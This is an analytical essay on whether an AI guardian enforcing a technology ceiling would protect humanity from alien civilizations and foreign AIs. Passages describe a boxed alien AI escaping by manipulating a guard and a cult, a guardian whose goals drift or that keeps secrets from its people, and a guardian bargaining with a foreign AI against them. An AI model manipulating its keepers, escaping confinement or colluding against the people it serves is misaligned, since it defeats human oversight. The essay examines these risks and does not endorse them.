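Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, argues from the history of the Cold War that attacking is usually riskier than not attacking. In 1954, a study group for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed starting a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious threat. The group's reasoning was much like Liu's. The United States didn't do it, partly because some Soviet weapons would have got through.

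An interstellar attacker escapes punishment in Korhonen's model only if four things go right. It must have identified the right targets, hit them hard enough and permanently destroyed the victim's ability to retaliate, and there must be no third civilization able and willing to attack it in response. The probability of punishment is

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no third party)

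An attacker that is 95 percent sure of each has an 18.5 percent chance of being attacked in return. At 90 percent, the chance is 34 percent.

The attacker would also be working with old information. Korhonen calculates that even if the galaxy contained a million evenly spread civilizations, neighbors would be about 200 light-years apart. The attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier, and its weapons would need at least another 200 years to arrive. By then the target might have colonies, or it might have been stronger than it looked from the start, since an advanced civilization could set up a weak-looking decoy to draw out attackers.

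A few survivors could also become a threat again. Korhonen says that 5,000 people growing at 1 percent a year could return to seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400 years at that rate, but that is still a short time for an attacker that wanted permanent safety.

The formula overstates the attacker's risk by treating every failed strike as if it led to punishment, when survivors might be too weak to retaliate or might prefer to hide. Korhonen acknowledges this uncertainty, but his equation doesn't include it. This omission matters a great deal for a capped civilization, whose survivors might never be able to retaliate.

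Korhonen also argues that a strong civilization gains no security by destroying one that can never hurt it. The neighbor he worries about most occupies only one planetary system but can build fast interstellar probes, each of which could serve as a devastating weapon. Such a civilization is easy to destroy, so it has good reason to fear everyone else and perhaps to strike first. A guardian that banned expansion while letting technology advance would turn humanity into that kind of neighbor.

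### The Hobbesian trap

Two civilizations may fight even if both would prefer peace. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) argues that aliens and humans could not reassure each other by radio. People can learn an unknown language by interacting with its speakers in a shared setting, which signals exchanged across light-years don't provide. Each side might then attack out of fear that the other will, a situation called a Hobbesian trap after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

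In a made-up example of this trap, two civilizations each get 10 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 6 and the other loses 100. If both attack, each loses 20. Peace is best for both, but holding back is the better choice only if the other side's chance of attacking is below about 5 percent. If the other side is equally likely to attack or hold back, holding back loses an average of 45 and attacking loses 7. Game theorists call attacking "risk-dominant" here because it is the better choice at those odds. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis see this as a reason to treat contact as a serious danger, though Dam quotes them as adding that it "might be premature" to conclude that we should strike first.

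Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, suggest how two civilizations could avoid a first strike. If we found one civilization nearby, there would probably be many others we hadn't seen. Since none of them has attacked us, something may be preventing attacks. Each side could then assume that the other is unlikely to attack, which in the example means a chance below 5 percent.

It isn't clear that a capped civilization could rely on this protection. If civilizations hold back because witnesses might punish them, that would protect Earth with or without a ceiling. But fear of retaliation by the victim wouldn't protect a capped Earth. Civilizations may also have failed to find one another, in which case contact would end the protection.

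The presence of many unseen civilizations could also make things worse. In *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, Navarro and Pereau (2026) consider a game in which many civilizations could anonymously destroy a planet that one of them has found. Each would rather another carried out the attack, but as the number of civilizations grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of attacking and *v* is the benefit of destroying the planet. If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, the chance approaches 90 percent. This result depends on anonymity, since attackers that others could identify would have more to lose.

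### When nobody knows who else is there

Dam examines 16 treatments of first strikes, ten of which assume that everyone knows who all the players are. His own model drops that assumption. In it, a civilization has located another and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. It wants to survive as long as possible, but it can never be sure it has found everyone who might respond.

Time in the model consists of a first step and *n* later ones. The chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks is *a*. Suppose that striking would give the civilization *m* more steps of survival, on average, than doing nothing, as long as no unseen party gets involved. Let *w* be the probability that one does. Striking remains the better choice under every belief about what unseen parties might do, provided that

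w ≤ m / (m + a(n − 1))

In this formula, *m* is what the civilization gains by striking if nobody else acts, and *a*(*n* − 1) is the most it could lose if somebody does. The loss is greatest if an unseen party destroys the civilization soon after the strike, but would have protected it through all the later steps if the civilization had held back. At the threshold, the gain times the chance that nobody else acts equals this maximum loss times the chance that somebody does.

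In Dam's main example, a neighbor is certain to attack. There are two later steps, and a civilization has a 90 percent chance of surviving a quiet step. The neighbor's attack succeeds 99 percent of the time, and a first strike against the neighbor succeeds 90 percent of the time.

1. With or without a strike, the civilization is there for the first step and has a 0.9 chance of reaching the second. That makes 1.9 steps.
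2. If it does nothing, its chance of reaching the third step is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.008. The total is 1.91 steps.
3. If it strikes, that chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 0.730. The total is 2.63 steps.
4. The gain from striking, *m*, is therefore 0.722. Since *a*(*n* − 1) is 0.9, the threshold is 0.722/1.622, or 0.445.

So even against a known aggressor, striking is the better choice under every belief only if the chance that an unseen party acts is at most 44.5 percent. This threshold falls to 39.8 percent over six later steps and 3.9 percent over 200, because the possible loss from striking keeps growing while the gain levels off. Over 200 steps, a strike gains about 7.3 steps of survival, but holding back could gain up to 179 if an unseen protector stepped in.

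If the probability is above the threshold, some belief about the unseen parties would favor a choice other than striking. That belief may be far-fetched, so striking isn't necessarily wrong. The threshold falls to 0.039 only if protectors can make a civilization almost certain to survive every step. If nobody helps, the threshold is 0.474 over 200 steps and hardly changes with the number of steps. Over six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if the nearest unseen party is far enough away to need five steps to respond instead of one.

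Unseen parties might even make a strike safer. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the civilization to a weak enemy, whose attack has only a 10 percent chance of destroying it. A much stronger enemy is then slightly less likely to find the civilization still there, which is just enough to make another target more attractive. The civilization survives for an average of 4.87 steps out of seven, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing. Dam recommends neither striking nor holding back, but his result gives reason to distrust any argument for a first strike based only on the two civilizations involved.

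Witnesses also matter in other models from 2026. Ou shows that a strike becomes less attractive when more third parties might see it. Dam describes a simulation by Kwan Hong Tan in which attacks make nearby observers more hostile and a dark forest appears only under certain conditions.

### What a ceiling would change

In Dam's example, the case for striking would be weaker if outsiders believed in the ceiling. A strike gains 0.722 steps if the neighbor is certain to attack, but nothing if it never will. If the chance of an attack is only 10 percent, the expected gain is about 0.072 steps and the threshold drops from 0.445 to about 0.074, so even a small chance that somebody else will get involved could be a reason to hold back.

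*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates the fear of being overtaken more directly. A strong civilization faces a weaker one that may soon surpass it. Attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target, so the strong civilization need not worry about survivors or witnesses. If attacking carries no penalty, it always attacks before the other can overtake it.

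The results change when attacking carries a moral penalty equal to a tenth of the loss from being destroyed. A strong civilization that knows the other is rational and has the same moral reluctance never attacks. If it thinks there is an even chance that the other is selfish, it attacks up to about 23 percent of the time, but only if it also thinks it is likely to be overtaken. That percentage is uncertain by nearly 25 points either way, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figure. The pattern suggests that a believable ceiling would help against a reluctant neighbor but might not help against one that has no scruples and nothing to lose by attacking. In a separate simulation where attacks brought neither gain nor loss, the stronger civilization still attacked on roughly half its turns.

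A permanent ceiling would also remove the pressure to attack soon. Korhonen compares hostile aliens who might be listening to us now with the United States before the first Soviet nuclear test. The aliens could probably do us great harm, but each year brings us closer to being able to retaliate. He thinks they would have to attack this century or face a civilization with a large presence in space. If humanity stayed at today's level, they could wait. They would have less reason to attack on weak evidence, but they could still attack successfully in a thousand years.

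Suppose an outsider thinks an uncapped humanity has a 10 percent chance of eventually destroying it, and is 95 percent sure of each of Korhonen's four conditions. Attacking carries an 18.5 percent risk, so the outsider is safer leaving us alone. If a ceiling prevents any survivors from ever retaliating, only the 5 percent risk from third parties remains. Attacking is then the safer choice unless the ceiling also lowers the outsider's estimate of the chance that humanity will destroy it from 10 percent to below 5 percent.

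| What the outsider believes | Risk if it leaves humanity alone | Risk if it attacks | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 10% | 18.5% | Leave humanity alone |
| No ceiling, and humanity is very dangerous | 30% | 18.5% | Attack |
| A ceiling that will last | 1% | 5% | Leave humanity alone |
| A ceiling that people may lift later | 10% | 5% | Attack |
| A ceiling that will last, and no third parties | 1% | 0% | Attack |

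These beliefs are invented for illustration, and the table leaves out the resources the attack itself would take. They show that a ceiling could prevent an attack or cause one. A ceiling makes attacking less attractive only if it reduces the outsider's fear more than it reduces the risk of attacking. A lasting ceiling would stop a very fearful outsider from attacking. But an only mildly worried outsider that had held back for fear of retaliation might attack if it thought people could lift the ceiling later.

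Outsiders would probably find it easier to see that we are weak than to be sure we will stay weak. Astronomers on another planet might notice that nobody has built solar collectors around the sun, but they couldn't inspect a guardian's goals. Distance makes a temporary ceiling even less reassuring. If humanity announced a 200-year ceiling on the day it began, a civilization 200 light-years away would get the message on the day it ended. Only a very long or permanent ceiling could reassure distant neighbors, but it would also leave people least able to defend themselves.

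If outsiders didn't know about the ceiling, they would judge both risks as if it didn't exist, and humanity would benefit from an unintentional bluff. If the guardian were exempt from the ceiling, outsiders who knew this would worry about the guardian instead of the people. It could retaliate, but it could also make the technological leap they feared, so the ceiling might do little to change their decision.

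### An imposed ceiling and a safety notice

Two devices in Liu's trilogy work much like ceilings. Whitman Cobb (2021) discusses both among the books' strategies in *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice*.

An enemy imposes the first ceiling. In the trilogy, an alien fleet sets out for Earth on a voyage of about four centuries. The aliens worry that human technology will overtake theirs before the fleet arrives, so they send sophons ahead of it. Sophons are computers built into single protons, and they stop progress in fundamental physics by corrupting the results of particle accelerators.

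The aliens no longer have to fear a human breakthrough, but they keep coming because they want Earth for themselves. A ceiling can discourage an attacker only if the attacker is acting mainly out of fear, and it makes invasion easier for one that wants the planet.

But in the story, people hold off the aliens without any new physics. They threaten to broadcast the location of the aliens' home so that a third civilization will destroy it, even though this would probably doom Earth too. The threat works until the aliens decide that the person in charge of it won't carry it out.

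A real civilization capped at today's level would still have radio transmitters, so it might be able to make a similar threat. It would have to know where its attacker came from, and a dangerous third party would have to be listening. Nobody knows whether any such party exists. A guardian charged with protecting humanity might also refuse to make a threat that could get everyone killed.

The second device, the cosmic safety notice, is one a civilization would impose on itself to show the rest of the universe that it is harmless. In the final book, a civilization can do this by permanently lowering the speed of light around its star until nothing inside can ever leave. No known physics would allow this, but the idea shows that a convincing promise of harmlessness would need a restriction that outsiders can see from far away and nobody inside can remove.

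A guardian's ceiling would probably meet neither condition. Outsiders couldn't see the rules inside the machine, and a machine able to control a whole civilization is itself a technology they might fear. A restriction that met both conditions would put people in serious danger, because they could never escape a dying star or prepare for an enemy that ignored the notice.

### Looking dangerous from far away

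Even well-meaning aliens might attack if humanity looked like a threat to others. In *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011), Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman warn against looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. Aliens who valued other species might stop us before we had spread too far to be destroyed. Industrial changes to Earth's atmosphere could be one sign of our growth. Korhonen has a similar worry that an interstellar probe could accidentally damage an inhabited world and look like an attack.

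A ban on expansion would reduce this danger more directly than a cap on technology would. A cap might not help if it left people with a growing, polluting industry and no way to replace it. But a ban would leave humanity much weaker against an expanding civilization from another galaxy.

The best policy therefore depends on what other civilizations exist. The dark forest argument applies only if civilizations are close enough to find and attack one another. If the model by Hanson and colleagues is roughly right, such neighbors are probably rare, and looking harmless within our own galaxy matters less than preparing for a distant expander. If our galaxy is crowded with quiet civilizations, looking harmless could matter much more.

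Very fast travelers might be especially hard to reassure. Reiss and Feng argue that a civilization living on ships so fast that time on board runs 10,000 times slower than outside would have good reason to fear newcomers. A 200-year ceiling would last about a week of ship time, so the travelers could hardly count on it to keep a rival from appearing.

Their ships would also be easy to damage. At that speed, hitting a 100-kilogram object would release about as much energy as the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. If the people on board could tolerate an acceleration of only about Earth's gravity, the ship could move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometers in a year, as measured outside the ship. Anyone who knew its path could destroy it by leaving objects in the way. Reiss and Feng think this vulnerability gives such civilizations a strong motive to hide, or to send out probes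 that destroy possible rivals before they become dangerous.

A ceiling at today's level probably wouldn't reassure the travelers, because people can already send objects such as the Voyager probes out of the solar system. A much lower ceiling that banned spaceflight might remove that threat, but it would also rule out most of the defenses a planet could use. Reiss and Feng mention that the travelers could instead make their routes unpredictable. This could protect them from many unknown rivals at once, without their having to find and destroy each one.

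## What if the newcomer is an AI, and could a guardian stand up to it?

Naudé expects any advanced civilization that people meet to be an artificial intelligence. He assumes that Earth is typical (the Copernican principle) and infers that AI elsewhere has probably developed much as it will here. In his account, a narrow system grows into one that can understand and rewrite itself. It improves until it far exceeds human intelligence, and within about forty years it controls its whole world as a singleton. After perhaps millions of years, it spreads through its galaxy. A civilization with a long head start would have finished all of this before anyone on Earth met it.

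The later stages haven't happened on Earth, so he is extending a forecast about one planet to all the others. But his conclusion is more plausible than the forecast. Living travelers would have to survive journeys of thousands or millions of years, while machines can switch themselves off until they arrive. A civilization that feared its own inventions might also have put a guardian in charge, and then a machine would still make the decisions about contact.

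A foreign AI, one built by or descended from another civilization, would be harder to deal with in one respect, because nobody on Earth would have shaped how it was built. Researchers who try to align an AI, meaning to give it goals that agree with human ones, do so while building it. They choose how to train it and can start again if it turns out badly. Naudé says there is "no obvious way" to align a foreign AI's interests with ours, even if researchers solve the problem for AI built here. People could only hope that it was harmless, bargain with it, or resist it.

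### Would a foreign AI be hostile?

Naudé cites an argument by Gale, Wandel and Hill (2020) that an AI may not see other AIs as threats or as resources to consume, and may do better by collaborating with them or avoiding them entirely. He also cites Lampton (2013), who suggests that advanced civilizations may explore by remote sensing and make whatever they need from local matter, so they would have no reason to take it from anyone.

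Some recent philosophy points the same way. Many writers on AI risk accept instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with almost any goal will want resources and power to achieve it. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique written in early 2026, cites work that weakens this thesis. It reports that Gallow (2024) modeled agents with randomly drawn preferences and found only weak statistical tendencies of this kind.

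But these arguments are about AIs in general, and the AIs people met wouldn't be a random sample. An AI that avoids others, or gets everything it wants from its own planetary system, never arrives. Visitors would come from whatever minority spreads, so peaceful AIs would make visits rarer without making the visitors any safer. An AI could still spread and leave inhabited planets alone, but the argument from Gale and his co-authors doesn't show that it would.

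Their argument is also about how AIs would treat one another. It may apply to a guardian more than to the people under it, since an AI that respects other AIs could think of humans as something like wildlife.

### Harmful messages

A foreign AI might not need to travel. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, point out that sending a malicious message takes fewer resources than sending battleships. Naudé, drawing on a 2022 essay by Matthew Barnett, describes two such messages. One contains code that installs the aliens' own programs once somebody downloads it, and the other gives instructions for a bomb disguised as a gift. Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, calls the transmission of a self-copying AI a "SETI-attack", after the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

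An expanding civilization has a reason to try this, because a message can reach places its ships have not. If the ships travel at half the speed of light, they have reached only one eighth of the volume of space that its earliest signals have. Slow expansion therefore gives other civilizations a long warning, but a harmful message could arrive during that time.

Skeptics doubt that a stranger could write such a program. Software has to fit the machine that runs it, and the senders would know nothing about human computers. To infect a telescope's computers while astronomers were only storing the data, a virus would need to exploit a flaw that the senders had never had a chance to find. It would be much easier to get people to run the program knowingly. The message could begin with arithmetic, move on to pictures, explain how to build a simple computer, and then supply a program for it. It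 is uncertain whether people could learn that much from a signal alone.

The program's size is a smaller obstacle. The human genome, which helps specify a brain that can learn, contains about 6 billion bits of information. A transmitter sending a million bits a second could send that much in under two hours. Sending an AI with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at eight bits each, would take about three months. At a thousand bits a second, sending the same AI would take about 250 years, which is not long for a sender that plans over millions of years.

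Hippke and Learned say that if such a message is plain text or a simple picture, people can study it fairly safely by printing it and examining it on paper. But studying a complex message requires letting a computer follow instructions from the aliens, because even a typesetting language can carry a program, and unpacking compressed data may take billions of steps.

"Message Decontamination Is Impossible" describes a scenario in which people run an alien AI on an isolated computer on the moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer and asks for 10 percent more computing power. It tells a guard whose daughter is dying that it can save her. News leaks out, and a cult forms to demand its release. The paper argues that the AI will eventually get out, because there is some chance of escape in every period.

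That last step also assumes that the yearly chance of escape doesn't fall too quickly. If it stayed at 1 percent, the AI would have an 87 percent chance of getting out within 200 years. If it started at 1 percent and halved every year as the jailers improved their methods, the total chance would never reach 2 percent. The jailers could also switch the machine off after a week. Hippke and Learned are right that nobody can guarantee a complex message is safe, but they haven't shown that disaster is inevitable. They judge the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

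Whether a ceiling makes the receivers safer depends on its height. The engineer Karl Jansky detected radio waves from the Milky Way in the early 1930s, before anyone had built an electronic computer. If he had found a program among them, people would have had years to study it before they could run it. A ceiling at that level would give similar protection, but a ceiling at today's level would leave plenty of computers that could run an alien program.

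A ceiling also makes an alien message more tempting. For people forbidden to do advanced research, the message might be the only source of more advanced medicines and machines. Anyone who resented the ceiling would have a reason to build what the message described.

On the other hand, capped people would have less need to gamble on listening to alien signals. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, an online essay, advises people to avoid such signals unless they are about to build a superintelligence that will destroy them anyway. In that case, the essay argues, listening becomes a plausible last resort because the senders might have built a friendly superintelligence. A ceiling that keeps people from building a dangerous AI removes that reason to listen.

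A guardian might also be better than humans at keeping an alien AI confined. Most of the escapes that Hippke and Learned describe rely on human weaknesses that a guardian wouldn't have, such as wanting to save a dying daughter. A guardian could use its surveillance systems to find copies of the message that amateur astronomers had recorded. It could also control what people send. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* suggests limiting the first exchanges to simple mathematics, since a malicious listener could use information about human biology to design a weapon.

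Recognizing a harmful message is harder. A commenter on *Could a single alien message destroy us*, an online post, argues that a panel of human experts would be nearly useless, because very few messages would be sophisticated enough to kill us but simple enough for the panel to catch. A guardian slightly smarter than the panel would do little better against a far more capable sender. Its safest rule would be to destroy every complex message unread, which wouldn't require it to understand the contents. People would then lose any honest help or warnings those messages contained.

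A guardian that reads the messages is dangerous because it controls so much. People elsewhere might still stop a program that took over one laboratory's computers, but a program that took over the guardian would also control the cameras and robots. A ceiling with a guardian therefore makes a successful attack less likely if the guardian leaves messages alone, but more damaging if it reads them.

### A guardian capped along with its people

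An opinion piece in Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news outlet, claims that people who failed to create an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most kinds of mental work, would have "no defence" against an extraterrestrial AI. If that is right, a human government that enforced a ceiling without AI would leave its people defenseless. The claim doesn't cover people living under a guardian, which is itself an AGI, but their safety would depend heavily on how capable the guardian was.

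Goertzel's AI Nanny would be largely bound by the technological ceiling it enforced. It could watch the sky, destroy suspicious messages, organize people in an emergency and defend Earth with whatever weapons the ceiling allowed. But it would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, and a mature alien AI might outclass it as much as it outclassed them.

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) describes a related problem for an "Ambassador" probe, whose onboard AI would talk to aliens on humanity's behalf. The paper argues that, at least in a limited formal case, the probe could not in general fully interpret the actions of a more capable alien AI or prove that its own dealings with that AI were safe. The intuition is that anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could make those moves too, and so wouldn't be the weaker player.

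A capped guardian would have the same limit but would still be useful. It could count ships and measure their speed, even if it couldn't tell whether an offer of friendship was honest.

A foreign AI could exploit two of the Nanny's goals. The Nanny's duty to hand control to a more intelligent AI isn't explicitly limited to one that people have built and tested, though Goertzel surely means that. The Nanny is also meant to be open to thoughtful critics, so a foreign AI might steer it by persuading those critics. Builders could fix both weaknesses with tighter wording if they thought of foreign AIs beforehand.

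Time might reduce the gap, because Goertzel forbids only rapid growth in intelligence. Suppose, crudely, that a guardian's abilities could grow by 1 percent every thousand years, with no other limit. They would grow by only about 6 percent during the 5,600-year warning of an expansion within our galaxy, but by a factor of about 21,000 in a million years. Against a distant expander, limiting how fast a guardian improves is therefore much less dangerous than limiting how capable it can eventually become.

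People would have to trust that this guardian had kept its original goals and stayed near its original level of intelligence. That is a lot to trust, but people would have some chance of noticing a change because the guardian's intelligence would be modest. It would fail by being overpowered or fooled.

### A guardian that keeps advancing

A guardian exempt from the ceiling could keep doing research while people did not. Given a few million years, it might reach technological maturity and match a foreign AI's knowledge. It could study alien messages far more skillfully than people could, build defenses throughout the solar system and, if its goals allowed, settle other systems for resources that one star can't provide.

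People would understand an advancing guardian less every century. If a capped guardian can't fully interpret a more capable alien, capped people can't fully interpret a more capable guardian either. After a million years, they might understand it no better than they understood the foreign AI. Their only advantage would be that their ancestors had chosen its first goals.

People would have to trust that the guardian's goals had survived every change it made to itself, and Goertzel thinks nobody knows how to ensure that. If the goals went wrong, the superintelligence built to protect people from aliens would become an enemy that already controlled their planet.

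An advancing guardian would also have to decide how much to tell the people it protects. Detailed reports on its discoveries would let them advance past the ceiling. If it kept everything secret, nobody could check any claim it made that a threat from space required some new sacrifice. It might let a few human inspectors learn more than everyone else, but they would then be above the ceiling too.

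### A guardian with a reserve

The third option is for a guardian to keep advanced technology in reserve and use it only in an emergency. The reserve might contain designs, finished weapons or a sealed copy of a more powerful AI. In ordinary times the guardian would be no stronger than a capped one, so people would have less to fear from it.

What the reserve could do would depend on what its builders put in it. Finished interceptors could be ready within hours, faster than any research program could produce them. But nothing in the reserve would be newer than the day it was sealed, and much of it would be untested, because a full test would mean using the forbidden technology.

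A sealed AI would be the most useful thing to store, since it could keep improving after its release. It would also be the most dangerous, because its builders would probably have locked it away only if they didn't know how to make it safe. Releasing it might then replace one superintelligence that people couldn't control with another.

People would have to trust the trigger for opening the reserve more than they trust the guardian's daily conduct. If the guardian had a one in 10,000 chance each year of opening the reserve by mistake, the total chance over a 200-year ceiling would be about 2 percent. Over 100,000 years a mistake would be almost certain, and an expanding civilization would most likely take thousands of times longer than that to arrive. A foreign AI could also provoke a false alarm, or move too quietly to set off the trigger.

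A reserve therefore suits a short ceiling much better than a permanent one. Long checks would make mistakes rarer if the threat was distant. But only finished weapons or a guardian that kept advancing would help against a threat that appeared with a few days' warning, and people would have to live beside those weapons or that guardian for as long as the ceiling lasted.

### A ceiling that spreads

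The newcomer might also be another civilization's guardian. People discussing AI online have suggested that an AI could permanently limit the technology of every civilization it reaches, including its builders', and otherwise leave them alone. It might spread on fast probes that nobody notices. Its builders' descendants could follow much later in slow ships, with fairly simple machines despite their civilization's great age.

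This would be a strange thing to build. The builders would need the skill to give an AI goals that stayed fixed for millions of years, and they would have to use it to give up most of what they could gain from the universe. Fear of extinction might lead them to do it, but most civilizations capable of building such a machine would probably choose something better.

The fear that a ceiling leaves people defenseless makes the scenario a little less strange. A guardian that took this danger seriously might decide that its people were safe only if nobody else could build a superintelligence either, and so impose the ceiling on everyone within reach as a defense. A ceiling that spread this way would also need only one founder, whereas civilizations that cap themselves would all have to make the same decision. But the founder would have to start early and stop or outrun every other expander.

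If the newcomer imposed its own technological ceiling on other civilizations, their people might be safe from extinction and still lose control of their future. If they already had a ceiling, the newcomer would have less to change, but their guardian would be an obstacle, because it would also be an advanced AI and the two couldn't both have the final say. If the newcomer replaced the guardian, the people might notice little, or they might find the new ceiling much lower.

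If this scenario is true, people on Earth will never build an unrestricted superintelligence. If they built one without interference, that would rule out a restricting AI already present and able to stop them. A failure to build one would be very weak evidence of such an AI, because research can fail for many ordinary reasons and the interference might be too subtle to notice.

### Would two superintelligences fight or bargain?

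Fighting is wasteful, so even selfish AIs have a reason to bargain. Suppose two equally strong AIs both want the same 100 galaxies, and a war would ruin 20 of them. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so it can expect 40 on average from fighting. If they split the galaxies evenly instead, each gets 50.

The case for a deal is stronger if the AIs are easily satisfied. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, observes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100. An AI with similar preferences would have little to gain from a risky war. Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligence such a goal might be easier than aligning it fully with human wishes.

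His larger argument concerns a "cosmic host", the being or beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilizations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists and may have norms, as human societies do. Its members might come to share values as they develop, or cooperate because each can predict how the others will choose. He concludes that any superintelligence people build should be a "good cosmic citizen", one that cooperates and respects those norms.

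If he is right, a foreign AI might arrive with rules about how to treat weaker civilizations. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* suggests that an AI may also hesitate to expand recklessly if it isn't sure who else is watching. But Bostrom's case for a host depends mostly on simulations and on a universe or multiverse far larger than the part we can see. He thinks it "very far from certain" that the observable universe contains any alien civilizations. So even a good argument for a host somewhere gives us little basis for predicting how the particular AI that reached Earth would behave.

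*What can we say about the cosmic host* adds several doubts. Messages between the stars take so long that two sides may get only one chance to agree. They can hardly check each other's conduct except where their territories meet. Cooperation by prediction works only if the two minds are similar enough, and minds with separate origins may not be. The paper also distinguishes a norm, which several parties uphold because each expects the others to, from domination, where a stronger party imposes a rule and gives up almost nothing to do so.

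A capped guardian facing a mature AI would be in the second position. The foreign AI could inspect everything in a single planetary system, but the guardian could never see most of what the AI controlled and would have to accept promises it could neither check nor enforce.

However, the guardian might deter a newcomer it couldn't defeat. If the newcomer would lose more by taking the solar system by force than one star was worth to it, it would do better to leave the star alone, unless it feared what humanity might become. A guardian that kept advancing could probably make the losses that high, and one with a good reserve might. A guardian capped near today's level probably could not, and its people would depend on the newcomer's goodwill.

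Bostrom thinks the host might object to a ceiling. A superintelligence could work out the cosmic norms and act on them far better than people can, so the host may want people to build one. If so, the host would disfavor any delay that made them much less likely ever to build it.

He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops to check its safety work, and the pause ends because competitors catch up. In the other, world leaders impose a global ban, and the agencies that enforce it gain power and reasons to extend it. He thinks the global ban raises the chance that nobody ever builds a superintelligence more than the developer's pause does. Goertzel's renewable 200-year ceiling is closer to the global ban, and a permanent ceiling on all AI would be worse still.

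The host might not object to a ceiling that bound only people. On Bostrom's account, the host wants this region to have a cooperative superintelligence, and a guardian that kept advancing could fill that role while the people under it stayed at the technology of 2100. The guardian might get along better with a foreign AI than with the people it was protecting, and strike a bargain that suited both machines. Its builders would have to make sure it kept bargaining on the people's behalf.

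## Is the threat too speculative to constrain a guardian?

Nobody has observed an alien civilization, let alone an AI built by one, so a guardian's builders might argue that the danger is too speculative to affect their design. They could add that the estimated arrival dates are hundreds of millions of years away, that growth might provoke an attack as easily as prevent one, and that people who let tiny chances of vast losses govern their decisions end up making absurd choices.

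### No evidence, distant dates and unclear advice

Even writers who take aliens seriously, such as Naudé, concede the lack of evidence. Naudé still calls the odds that humans are alone almost vanishingly small, because there are so many planets. He cites an estimate of about 7 × 10²⁰ rocky planets around small, dim stars alone, and points out that if intelligent life arose on only 1 percent of planets like these, there would be billions of civilizations. But the 1 percent is an assumption, and the answer depends mainly on the true probability, which nobody knows. If it were one in 10²² per planet, the expected number of civilizations on all those planets would be 0.07.

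Naudé also suggests that the silence may confirm the danger, since dangerous aliens would hide. But an empty universe would be silent too.

Fiction may make alien invasion seem more likely than it is. Bostrom (2002) warns of this "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks*, an early survey of threats to humanity's survival. People have seen many films in which heroes drive off invaders and hardly any in which humanity simply dies out. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* makes a similar criticism of the literature on contact, much of which assumes a scenario drawn from the author's hopes and fears.

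A few people think aliens may already be here. Lane (2025) argues that this hypothesis deserves an open scientific hearing, and that the pseudoscience around it doesn't justify treating it as taboo. That is reasonable, but a hypothesis can deserve a hearing before anyone has good evidence for it. Hanson thinks aliens are plausibly behind some UFOs, though he is more confident that distant expanders exist. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* he guesses that such visitors would come from an old, slow-changing civilization that forbids its members to expand, and that they would be here to enforce the same rule on us. They would presumably welcome a guardian that banned expansion, so their presence would not be a reason to oppose one.

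A stronger reason to set the danger aside is that it is far off. Bostrom thinks the chance of running into aliens any time soon is very small. He imagines an attack only in the far future, after humanity has spread between galaxies, and classes it as a "whimper" because such a large civilization would take a long time to conquer. He calls it "something we can safely delegate to future generations", since nobody can do anything about it now. Naudé reports that Toby Ord dismisses the danger from an alien AI in a single paragraph of *The precipice* (2020), another survey of existential risks.

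Ord also argues that people have little to fear from nature in the next century. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) quotes him as saying that the natural risk of extinction can't be as high as 1 percent per century, because humans have already survived about 2,000 centuries. At 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. The same record is also evidence against frequent alien attacks, but it can't rule out rare ones, since a risk of one in 2,000 per century would have left humans a 37 percent chance of surviving this long. Bostrom adds that only survivors can look back on past dangers, so humanity's survival may be partly luck and a poor guide to the future.

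The builders could also argue that letting people advance might help them defend themselves, but might also alarm a neighbor that would have ignored a backward planet. If the two effects are about equally likely, fear of aliens gives the guardian no reason to prefer either allowing advancement or preventing it. This argument holds for nearby civilizations that attack out of fear, but not for a distant expander that takes every star it reaches, because it would come whether or not humanity advanced. The estimates of arrival times are about expanders of this kind, so uncertainty about provocation doesn't cancel the danger.

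### Pascal's mugging

The last part of the objection is about how to reason with very small probabilities. The usual method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total, called the expected value. This works well for ordinary insurance but can go badly wrong when the stakes have no upper limit.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named a thought experiment about small chances of huge rewards "Pascal's mugging". The name alludes to Blaise Pascal, who argued that the infinite reward of heaven makes belief in God a good bet even if God is unlikely to exist. In a common version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a magical reward. You don't believe him, so he offers a bigger reward. If you think there is some fixed chance that he is telling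 the truth, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good deal.

Philosophers call a way of making choices fanatical if, for any certain benefit and any tiny probability, it ranks the long shot higher when the prize is big enough. Expected-value reasoning is fanatical if value has no limit.

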